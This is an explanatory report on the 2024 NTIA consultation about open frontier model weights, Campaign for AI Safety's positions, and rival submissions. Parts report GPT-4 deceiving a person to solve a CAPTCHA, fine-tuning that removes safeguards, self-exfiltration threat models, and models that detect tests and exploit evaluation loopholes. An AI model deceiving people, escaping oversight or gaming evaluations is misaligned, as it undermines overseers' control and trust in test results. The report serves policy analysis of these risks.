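# Campaign for AI Safety's 2024 comment to NTIA on open frontier model weights

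## What NTIA asked in 2024, and why model weights were in dispute

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public whether the government should support the release of powerful AI models that anyone can download, restrict it, or leave it alone. NTIA is part of the US Department of Commerce and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Companies, researchers, advocacy groups and many private individuals answered. Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group founded in Australia, reportedly urged limits on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. NTIA published its report to the president that July.

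### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A trained AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights, which determine the output it gives for any input. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples. This is expensive, but copying the resulting file costs little, so it matters a great deal who has a copy.

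The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and get answers. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, describes what follows from posting model weights. One consequence is that anyone can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A user might fine-tune a model on a language that its developer neglected, but a user can also remove the developer's safeguards this way and share the altered copy. Closed models have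 this problem too, since users find wordings that get around the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send and mix safety data into any fine-tuning it allows, and neither defence works reliably once the weights are public.

The developer also cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so there was no obvious place to send a takedown request. In 2026, *Beyond the Binary* still described release as irreversible and existing governance frameworks as unequipped for the risks.

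Finally, an open-weight model runs on machines the user owns or rents. This lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential records to the developer, but it also means that nobody is watching for misuse. NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models mostly need commercial data centres, where legal demands still have some effect. Such demands are much harder to enforce when a model is small enough to run on a laptop.

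### Between open and closed

NTIA's request noted that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a range, and cited earlier work on the levels in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The last column of the table below follows from who holds the weights at each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer cut off access later? |
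|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Announcements at most | DeepMind's Gopher | No access to cut off |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only for steps not yet taken |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through a simple interface | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Queries from other software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
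| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) points out that people use "open source" for both of the bottom two rows, and it calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. The important distinction for the 2024 dispute is between the fourth row and the fifth, where the developer releases the weights.

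Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a schedule rather than a kind of access. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. Staging is meant to reveal problems while the release is still limited. It depends on the developer keeping control of the later stages, which can fail. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. If a staged release ends in public weights, the developer still loses control of them, but later and with more information.

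The more ambitious compromise is structured access, in which a developer lets chosen people use or study a model in set ways without publishing its weights. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model file is both information and a tool. A developer can share the tool and keep the information. This takes two sets of controls. The first governs use, such as who may log in and for what purpose. The second stops users from modifying or reproducing the model, because they could otherwise rebuild it without the first set.

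Shevlane uses a chatbot called DialoGPT to argue that developers can't simply publish part of a model and hold back the dangerous part. Researchers at Microsoft worried about DialoGPT's offensive outputs, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and had the whole model. With "how to" information, Shevlane argues, there is no point at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. A developer who later regrets sharing the information also cannot revoke it.

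One objection to structured access is that it leaves a few companies deciding who may use the technology. Shevlane replies that developers could hand those decisions to others, or governments could regulate them. That is possible, but nobody had built the institutions to do it, and Solaiman counts the concentration of power as a drawback of gating. NTIA also uses "structured access" more broadly than Shevlane does, to include giving the weights themselves to vetted researchers. Solaiman warns that people in the same circles share what they have, so gated downloads can spread beyond the people approved to have them in a way that access through a server does not.

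### The executive order

NTIA held the consultation because Section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to gather views through NTIA on models with widely available weights and to send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. Both were due within 270 days, by late July 2024. The section listed removable safeguards as a security risk and research, including safety research, as a benefit. It did not limit what anyone could publish.

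The order confined the exercise to what it called dual-use foundation models. To count as one, a model must meet several conditions at once. Its developer must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", parameters being, near enough, another word for weights. It must be applicable in a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such dangers:

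- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last of these placed loss of control alongside weapons and hacking in a legal definition. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and evades oversight. Advocates of limits who worried mainly about that risk therefore did not have to argue that it was relevant.

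The definition also covers a model that is harmless as shipped if someone could easily make it dangerous through fine-tuning. Under the order's explicit terms, technical safeguards do not exempt a model. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents is therefore treated the same as one that answers, if the underlying model contains the knowledge.

The size condition is weaker. NTIA read "tens of billions" as a floor of 10 billion parameters but conceded that it tracks capability poorly. Many highly capable open-weight models fell below the floor even in 2024, and better training methods let newer, smaller models match older ones above it. Biological design tools were only beginning to reach 10 billion parameters, but NTIA thought sufficiently capable ones of any size belonged in the discussion. A restriction based on this definition would have missed some of the models it was meant to cover,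 and probably more each year.

### The request for comment

In a request for comment, a US agency publishes a notice asking the public for written views, which it files in a numbered docket. NTIA's request appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 26 February 2024, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Comments were due 30 days later, on 27 March. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the usual range for proposed regulations, so the comment period was at the short end even by that standard. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained about the 30-day period.

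The notice has nine numbered questions. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of how NTIA ran this consultation, Aaronson (2025) counted 52, including sub-questions.

Question 1 asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether weights should count as widely available once they reach a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. Question 1b asked how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one, since that gap is the time available to prepare. The answer has since changed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so a limit on publication that applied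 only in the US would not affect them.

Questions 2 and 3 asked about the risks and benefits of open models, including how they compare with those of closed models. The comparison matters because a danger that closed models pose equally is a poor reason to restrict only open ones. Question 4 covered other components, such as training data and code, and question 6 covered competition and licensing.

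In part 5d of its technical question, the part most relevant to limits, NTIA asked whether there are ways to regain control over weights that have already become widely available, what they cost, and how reliable they are. If no such method works, a government that wants to restrict a model has to act before its release, on evidence from a model that few outsiders have been able to examine.

Question 7 covered government action. In 7a NTIA asked what legal, security or other measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights, or limit their end use. In 7d it asked what part the US government should play in setting risk metrics and standards, and in "supporting or restricting the availability" of weights. That last half-sentence is the most direct invitation in the notice to argue for or against limits. Other parts of question 7 concern how a limit might work, including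 whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, who should write those standards, and whether particular people should or should not have access. In question 8 NTIA asked about thresholds, including whether the order's cutoff of 10^26 computing operations used in training would remain a useful measure of risk.

NTIA proposed no restriction of its own. If anything, its introduction to the questions leaned towards openness. It discussed the benefits to small firms, science, competition and democracy at some length before turning to misuse and the lack of monitoring.

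### Who answered, and what a comment could do

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362 and does not explain the larger number. Aaronson counted 326 after removing duplicates. Individuals sent 241 of these (74%), and firms sent 30. Of the individuals, 81 withheld their names.

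In Aaronson's reading, most commenters favoured openness, though many also listed risks. Aaronson found that most commenters had a direct stake in the matter, so their views should not be taken for public opinion. Aaronson also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% favoured open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it. However, the poll's respondents had just read a summary of the arguments that mentioned biological weapons, which may have influenced their answers.

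NTIA was not deciding by the number of comments on each side. Even an agency writing a binding regulation may not do that, according to the Office of the Federal Register; it has to reason from the whole record and respond to major criticisms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* says that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. The 2024 request was not a rulemaking. Comments entered the public record and could inform a report to the president, but section 4.6 said only that the report should draw on the input and imposed no duty to answer anyone's argument.

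Aaronson thinks NTIA made little use of the comments it received, and says the report "barely referred" to them. Aaronson had hoped to ask NTIA staff why, but NTIA cancelled the conversation. The complaint has some merit, but NTIA says in the report that its findings rest in large part on public feedback. It also says that commenters generally agreed with its decision to look at marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. So the comments had some influence on how NTIA framed the problem. It is not known how much weight staff gave to any single submission, and a group asking for limits, outnumbered in the docket, had to hope that staff would judge comments on their arguments.

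## Campaign for AI Safety and its comment

Campaign for AI Safety began as a two-person project and was less than a year old when NTIA opened the docket in February 2024, so it could offer the agency little besides arguments. Searches by docket number, group name and signatory did not turn up the text of any comment from the group. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the group filed one and, if it did, when, who signed it and exactly what it requested. But the group wrote a good deal in 2023, and its newsletters and submissions show what it wanted before NTIA asked for comments.

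### How the group began

Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, founded the group in the spring of 2023. The founding post, *Campaign for AI Safety*, appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum where people had long discussed AI risk. Samoylov wrote that the campaign was so far "just me and my wife", and asked for help from people in advertising, law, politics and similar fields. Samoylov began the post by agreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. People at a White House press conference had recently laughed at a question about that argument. Samoylov thought they would stop laughing once the public understood the dangers, since few people laugh at nuclear weapons.

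Samoylov was new to the subject, having dismissed human-level AI as nonsense until a couple of weeks earlier. Several readers urged caution. One warned of the "unilateralist's curse", in which whoever is most optimistic about a risky step takes it on everyone's behalf. Another preferred to leave decisions to AI researchers because politicians would most likely be "clueless". Samoylov agreed to consult more widely but kept the same goal. Samoylov thought nobody would solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) any time soon, so the best course was to stop progress on new capabilities indefinitely, which would require laws.

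Campaign for AI Safety slightly softened its description of its aim during 2023. In July, it advocated "a stop on the advancement of AI capabilities" in its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). In its *Submission* (2023) to the same inquiry, dated 19 October, it wrote "certain AI capabilities" instead.

### Testing messages and drafting a treaty

Samoylov approached the campaign as a market researcher would. In an early newsletter, Samoylov reported a balance of $2,073.24, less than a week's running costs, and a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. Samoylov had noticed that the advertisement needed to mention AI more than once because some listeners tune in halfway through. The main project that month was a series of surveys meant to produce a handbook on how to talk about existential risk from AI and how to call for a moratorium.

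By June, Campaign for AI Safety was testing alternatives to "godlike AI", a phrase older people had responded to poorly. It found that no phrase of similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both agreement and concern. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" worried people more, but fewer agreed with them, while more people agreed with "superintelligent AI species" but fewer were worried by it. The group kept "godlike AI" as a working term, especially for the young. Such tests measure how well a message persuades, which was of little use with NTIA's staff, who had to judge whether the claims were true.

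The group also ran a student competition to draft a treaty imposing a moratorium on large-scale AI capabilities research and development. Four of the six judges worked at Australian universities. Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee won first place as a team, and the group published the entries free of copyright. Its petition to the Australian parliament, number EN5163, attracted less interest, with 53 signatures in late June according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023).

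The group had more success with an opinion poll it commissioned from the Australian firm Roy Morgan. Campaign for AI Safety reported that 57% of Australians thought AI created more problems than it solved, and that one in five expected a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. However, the 57% most often cited job losses and misuse as their reasons, and someone can hold that view without wanting a moratorium.

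### The inquiries it answered

Between June and October 2023 the group made at least seven submissions to public inquiries in three countries, two of them to the same inquiry in New South Wales.

| Inquiry | When the group answered |
|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, on foundation models | By early June |
| UK government, on its "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation | 20 June |
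| New South Wales parliament, on AI (copyright only) | 2 July |
| Australian government, on responsible AI | August |
| South Australian parliament, on AI | By September |
| Canadian government, on a code of practice for generative AI | September |
| New South Wales parliament, on AI (broader submission) | 19 October |

In early June the group also planned to answer an earlier NTIA request for comment, on AI accountability, with responses due on 12 June 2023. CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), an AI policy organisation's guide for commenters, gives the docket number as 230407-0093. The 2024 docket on model weights is easy to confuse with this one because its number, NTIA-2023-0009, includes the year 2023. Samoylov's late-June update mentions the British response of 20 June but no response to NTIA, so the group may have missed that deadline.

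### Where it drew the line in October 2023

The group set out its positions most fully in the October submission to New South Wales. It asked the state to ban the development of general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. It cited a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, that called for a pause at the same level. Under the proposal, officials would monitor power use in data centres to detect illegal training, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report computing activity. Offenders would face criminal penalties and fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover.

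The group proposed a much lower limit for use by the state government, banning models whose training took more than 10^23 computing operations, roughly the amount used for the original GPT-3 in 2020. That is a thousandth of the 10^26 cutoff on which NTIA later asked for views. Campaign for AI Safety conceded that better algorithms and data might produce more powerful AI with less computing, and proposed letting a minister ban particular technologies as their dangers became apparent. The government would also have to avoid models of any size that showed signs of dangerous capabilities, such as deception, acquiring weapons or spreading copies of themselves.

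The group expected the lower limit not to disrupt business because it thought OpenAI's most-used services fell below it. This is hard to believe, since in July the group had described ChatGPT as using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both successors to GPT-3. Its October submission also includes guidelines for public servants' use of ChatGPT, which the limit would probably have prevented.

The group based both limits on a judgement that AI had already reached "an optimal level" and that existing models would bring benefits for many more years. If that was right, stopping would mean giving up little. But the group did not try to estimate the possible benefits of better models, which is a large gap in a case for forgoing them.

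The group was more realistic about what one Australian state could achieve. It expected the ban to have little impact in New South Wales because hardly any frontier development took place there, and defended the ban as a response to scientists' warnings. For models from elsewhere, it proposed that if countries such as the US or the UK began licensing AI developers, New South Wales should accept high-risk systems only from licensed ones.

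### The arguments from copying, misuse and control

The October argument most relevant to model weights is two sentences long. The group wrote that once overly powerful systems exist, it is hard to prevent misuse "and they can be copied". It concluded that the prudent course was to prevent their creation.

This conclusion goes further than the premises require. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can copy the model only if someone steals or leaks them. Someone worried only about copying could therefore accept good security and a ban on publishing weights. To rule out creating the model at all, the group needed to show either that secrecy would fail or that a powerful model is dangerous even in its developer's hands.

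The group did offer an argument of the latter kind, writing that developers do not understand how their models work inside and have not yet reliably shown that they can control them. In its example, a single jailbreak or "hallucination" (a confident falsehood) might cause people to lose control of dams, electricity or air traffic. That is a good reason to keep unreliable software out of such infrastructure, but it hardly supports a ban on developing the software for other purposes. The group's list of dangerous capabilities, which includes deception and self-proliferation, comes closer to the loss of control that Executive Order 14110 describes.

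The group's most alarming evidence on misuse was an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an hour with chatbots, students with no scientific training obtained instructions for engineering four potential pandemic pathogens and the names of suppliers unlikely to verify orders. The group concluded that non-experts could use such chatbots to "identify, acquire and release" dangerous viruses. The experiment reasonably supports the claim that they could identify them, but it did not test the laboratory skills the students would have needed to make anything from the instructions.

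Several of the group's other examples involved GPT-4. In one, the model pretended to be blind so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Another was ChemCrow, a chemistry tool built on GPT-4, whose creators acknowledged that someone could repurpose it to design chemical weapons. GPT-4 was a closed model, as were the chatbots the group named in its account of the MIT experiment. This evidence, if it holds up, is a reason to worry about capable models in general, but it does not show that publishing weights adds to the danger, which is the comparison NTIA was to ask commenters to make.

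In its July submission, Campaign for AI Safety made the less familiar argument that enforcing copyright would make AI safer. It wanted developers to get specific consent before training on anyone's work and to publish references to all their training data. It reasoned that researchers could use these references to work out whether a model's dangerous abilities were new or merely repeated from its training data. This is sensible, and it means the group favoured more openness about one part of AI systems, the training data.

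The group also hoped that enforcement would reduce the concentration of power in AI companies, and that the time needed to comply would slow the race between them. A delay is plausible, but enforcement could either reduce or increase concentration, because the richest companies can best afford to negotiate with millions of copyright holders. The group counted fine-tuning as training, so a small firm adapting a downloaded model would also have needed consent.

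### What it said about weights

The group's clearest statements about model weights in 2023 were about a protest. In its September newsletter, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) invited supporters to join the activist Holly Elmore outside Meta's San Francisco office on the 29th, with the line "Meta's open AI model weights risk our safety!" In its October newsletter, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) called this a "vital protest" against the proliferation of weights. The group evidently opposed what Meta was doing, but neither newsletter gives a supporting argument, a threshold or a proposed rule.

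Anything more specific has to be inferred from the group's other positions, which support different conclusions. A ban on developing models beyond GPT-4 would leave no weights above that level to publish, so a separate rule on publication would matter only for weaker models. Under the October submission, companies could still develop those. Yet the group backed a protest against the release of Meta's open-weight models, which in September 2023 were weaker than GPT-4. Perhaps it wanted a lower limit for publication than for development, or objected to the precedent.

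The group's liability proposal would presumably have led some developers to keep their weights private, even without a ban. It wanted an injured person to be able to sue the business that used an AI system, the company that provided it, and the laboratory that "trained and released" it. For an open-weight model, this could make the developer liable for altered copies that it can't see or withdraw. The licensing proposal is harder to apply to open-weight models, since a state can refuse to buy from an unlicensed supplier much more easily than it can stop residents from downloading a free file.

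These positions bear on some of NTIA's later questions, mainly those about thresholds and the government's role in restricting availability. The remark about copying suggests that the group would have been pessimistic about anyone regaining control of published weights. But the New South Wales submissions do not address how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, what researchers and small firms gain from open weights, or whether hosting sites should refuse unsafe models.

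In its September newsletter, the group welcomed recent US bills but complained that no current proposal would prevent or delay superintelligent AI. In late October it was paying for billboards in London that called for a pause on AI scaling, and it was still updating its main policy document. It is unclear whether the group finished that update or stayed active in the four months before NTIA opened the docket.

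## The case for limits and the case against, in the fuller submissions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also answered NTIA and shared the Campaign's fear of catastrophe. They asked for less than the Campaign had asked of New South Wales, since neither told NTIA to stop the development of stronger models. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere gave the most detailed replies to this kind of argument, along with two policy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for Data Innovation.

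### Where the advocates of limits drew the line

MIRI (2024) began by conceding that current AI systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It mainly wanted to set a precedent for later systems. It proposed that developers should publish weights only if one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. In particular, nobody should publish a model that could meaningfully help malicious people cause such harm or lead careless people to cause it by accident.

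MIRI wanted testers, including some from outside the company, to check whether a model qualifies by trying to get its help with dangerous tasks. They would use every feasible enhancement, such as better prompts or additional tools. If they had good reason to think they had drawn out the model's full abilities and still got no meaningful help, it might be safe to release. But MIRI also wrote that nobody can currently establish the limits of a model's abilities, even after training. Read strictly, that would rule out publishing almost any model much stronger than those of 2024. A regulator would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and MIRI did not suggest an amount.

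MIRI wanted public authorities to monitor and audit developers and to prevent releases that were against the public interest. It also wanted a regulator with the power to change computing thresholds quickly. It estimated that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A model that took 10^26 operations, the executive order's threshold, would therefore take about an eighth as many two years later and no longer meet the threshold. MIRI proposed basing thresholds on forecasts and eventually replacing them with a direct measure of dangerous abilities.

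The Center for AI Policy, which its executive director had described as dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from future AI (Larsen, 2023), submitted a briefer comment. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) makes two main recommendations: develop better ways to predict when highly capable AI might arrive, and prevent the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available. The group's summary of the comment does not define "high-risk", so it is hard to tell which models the second would have covered.

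### Releases that nobody can undo

MIRI stressed that release is irreversible, and its opponents agreed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties nonprofit, gave examples of steps against misuse that only the developer of a closed model can take. Microsoft changed the filters on its image generator after people used it to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs, which sells voice synthesis, blocked the user behind robocalls that imitated President Biden.

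The best reply is that permanence matters only if the thing released is harmful, since anything on the open web is equally hard to withdraw. Castro (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, adds that a new danger doesn't always call for restricting the technology. When bank robbers such as John Dillinger started using getaway cars, the US government put more resources into law enforcement and left cars legal. This point about remedies is fair, but governments also register cars and license drivers, and they would struggle to do the same for downloaded models and their users.

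Because release is permanent, wrongly publishing a model is a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding it, which the developer can correct by publishing the next year. This matters most if dangers come to light late. MIRI warned that wide experimentation might bring out unexpected abilities in a model that had seemed harmless, and *Beyond the Binary* argues that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. But withholding a model prevents research and products that people could have built in the meantime. Permanence therefore supports testing before release more strongly than it supports never releasing.

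### Safeguards that users can remove

By 2024, researchers had shown that removing the safety training from published weights cost very little. MIRI concluded that once weights are public, how people access a model makes little difference to the risk.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's answer, a good one for its time, was that some of the same research had found the same weakness in a closed model. The researchers had fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's own service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A small amount of harmful training largely undid the safeguards in both, and even innocent fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably more likely to give harmful answers. In another study, researchers got past GPT-4's protections 95% of the time after fine-tuning it through the same kind of service.

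These results show that closed models were less secure than their developers might have wanted. OpenAI could still tighten its service afterwards, which Meta could not do with Llama 2, so a closed model's safety advantage depends on how hard its developer works to secure it. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected enforcement to be about as inconsistent as it is on social networks.

The problem has persisted in models released after 2024. *Beyond the Binary* cites tests of R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, in which new ways around safeguards developed as quickly as the safeguards did. It also cites a finding that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), R1 illustrates why old weaknesses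 matter more in newer models, since better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get past the safeguards.

MIRI mentioned research towards one remedy, "self-destructing" models, which developers train to be unusually hard to fine-tune for specified tasks. If this worked well, a model without dangerous abilities might be safe to publish, because users could not easily add them. It would not help with a model that already had them.

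### The marginal-risk test and biological weapons

MIRI thought AI might help attackers more than a search engine does. A model can combine scattered information and explain it at the user's level, and it might automate parts of a cyberattack. Opponents of limits asked how much more a model helps than a search engine, and whether open models help more than closed ones. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues had already called this the critical question in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), and had found little evidence on it.

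Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the test in six steps in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The last column of the table below applies each step to biological misuse.

| Step | What the assessor asks | Example: a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A person with little laboratory experience and no state backing gets advice from a downloaded model |
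| 2. Existing risk | How great is the danger without open models? | Much of the information is already online |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops people now? | The need for skill, materials and a laboratory; some screening of people who order DNA |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, or only a closed model |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society respond? | Stricter DNA screening, earlier detection of outbreaks, better medical countermeasures |
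| 6. Uncertainty | What could make the answer wrong? | Stronger models, more skilled users, specialised biology tools |

Testing the fourth step requires an experiment, and two recent ones were available in March 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology reported that RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar exercise with GPT-4 and saw slight improvements on two of five measures, but they were not statistically significant. The center added that the main obstacles to an attack are material and logistical, so better information might not make an attack more likely. Neither exercise tested this claim, because neither required participants to do laboratory work.

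*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could use both. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

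Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed it, a difference that was not significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group generally got further through the procedures. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

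The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several from OpenAI, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out during the trial. All are closed models, so the trial compares AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. But they ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that catch dangerous exchanges. Their results are therefore closer to what a person could get from an equally capable open model, whose developer cannot enforce such filters.

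So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and they studied novices, who may be bad at noticing when a model is wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then. The trial is good evidence that those who doubted the biological danger of 2024's models were mostly right, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

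Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models which find software flaws automatically added little cyberattack risk, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Models are now much stronger, so an assessor would need to repeat this part of the test.

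The test does not always favour openness. Stanford HAI (2024), a submission signed by 21 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, covers studies of seven kinds of misuse. The researchers found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in six of them. The exception was AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In a preliminary assessment of their own, they also found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping the spread of these models was generally not feasible, and suggested cracking down on the specially tailored versions and on the distribution of the images. This is a problem for opponents of limits, because the models could no longer be recalled by the time there was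 enough evidence to satisfy their test.

The two sides disagreed about what should happen while evidence was missing. Stanford HAI wanted "substantial empirical evidence" of marginal risk before the government placed substantive requirements on developers, and asked it to fund the research. MIRI wanted evidence of safety before a developer published a model's weights. Little evidence of either kind existed in 2024, so whoever set the default would largely decide the outcome. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations in 2026 still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm could follow, because users can keep modifying the model.

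### Systems that escape control

MIRI's greatest fear was of AI that acts on its own. A sufficiently capable system might copy its weights somewhere its developer could not monitor, which MIRI called "self-exfiltration". MIRI thought that major developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or more careless groups running the same model would be less likely to take the precautions. Publishing the weights also puts copies on unmonitored machines without the system having to copy itself there, and shutting down the developer's servers would not stop a copy that started to cause harm. MIRI said that this risk probably did not apply to the models of the time.

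The Center for Democracy & Technology answered that such risks were speculative, even according to many of the experts who raised them. It said the main arguments came from philosophers writing before modern language models existed and had changed little since. It also found it unclear how a rogue system would get the physical means to do enormous damage. The center disputed the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, citing research in which the jumps became smooth curves under a different measure of performance. Still, it agreed that nobody should dismiss the danger outright, because the harm could be so large.

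The marginal-risk test, at least as its designers used it, is of little help in assessing loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues set aside takeover scenarios in a footnote and acknowledged that their framework cannot account for risks that nobody has yet understood. A group mainly concerned about loss of control could accept everything they wrote about phishing and disinformation without changing its position.

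One part of MIRI's case has become stronger. In 2024 it warned that models might notice when they were being tested and behave differently, citing a single incident with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This does not show that any model would try to escape, but it makes a clean test result less reassuring, which is a serious matter when the release cannot be undone.

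### What limits would cost

Safety researchers use open weights, and MIRI considered this an important reason to keep current models open. An outside auditor who has the weights can look inside the model for a problem, while one who sees only a closed model's outputs is mostly guessing which inputs might reveal it. The Center for Democracy & Technology described a study of covert racial bias whose researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the numbers they needed. Much of the evidence that safeguards are fragile also came from open models. Other researchers had used Vicuna, an open model, to discover attacks that they could then try on GPT-4.

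For future models, MIRI proposed that the government promote limited access for researchers, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme. That would preserve some of the benefit. But more than 300 researchers had complained in an open letter that AI companies suspended accounts and changed their terms to deter some evaluations. The Center for Democracy & Technology did not want a public programme to depend on companies donating access. It also worried that lessons from older open models might not carry over to stronger ones. Stanford HAI, however, acknowledged that some safety research needs training data as well as weights.

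The argument about competition starts from the cost of training, which Kapoor and colleagues put at around $6 million in rented computing for the Llama 2 models. Most small firms could not pay that, but Meta's release meant they did not have to. Limits on publication would leave such firms dependent on a few suppliers of closed models. Bommasani and colleagues thought that licensing and liability for downstream harm would also burden open developers most. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its comment, the venture capital firm a16z went further and suggested that some AI companies talked up the risks of open models to protect themselves from rivals. That may be true of some companies, but it can hardly explain the position of MIRI, which had no models to sell. Stanford HAI said open models were unlikely to do much about concentration among chipmakers and owners of computing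 power.

Castro argued that if the US restricted its own firms, China and others would fill the gap, leaving the US with less influence over the models people used. Developers in France, the United Arab Emirates and China were already publishing large open models in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that only one of the largest models on one popular leaderboard, Llama 2, was American. An advocate of limits would need either an international agreement or an argument that slowing American releases was worthwhile on its own, and MIRI's submission contains neither.

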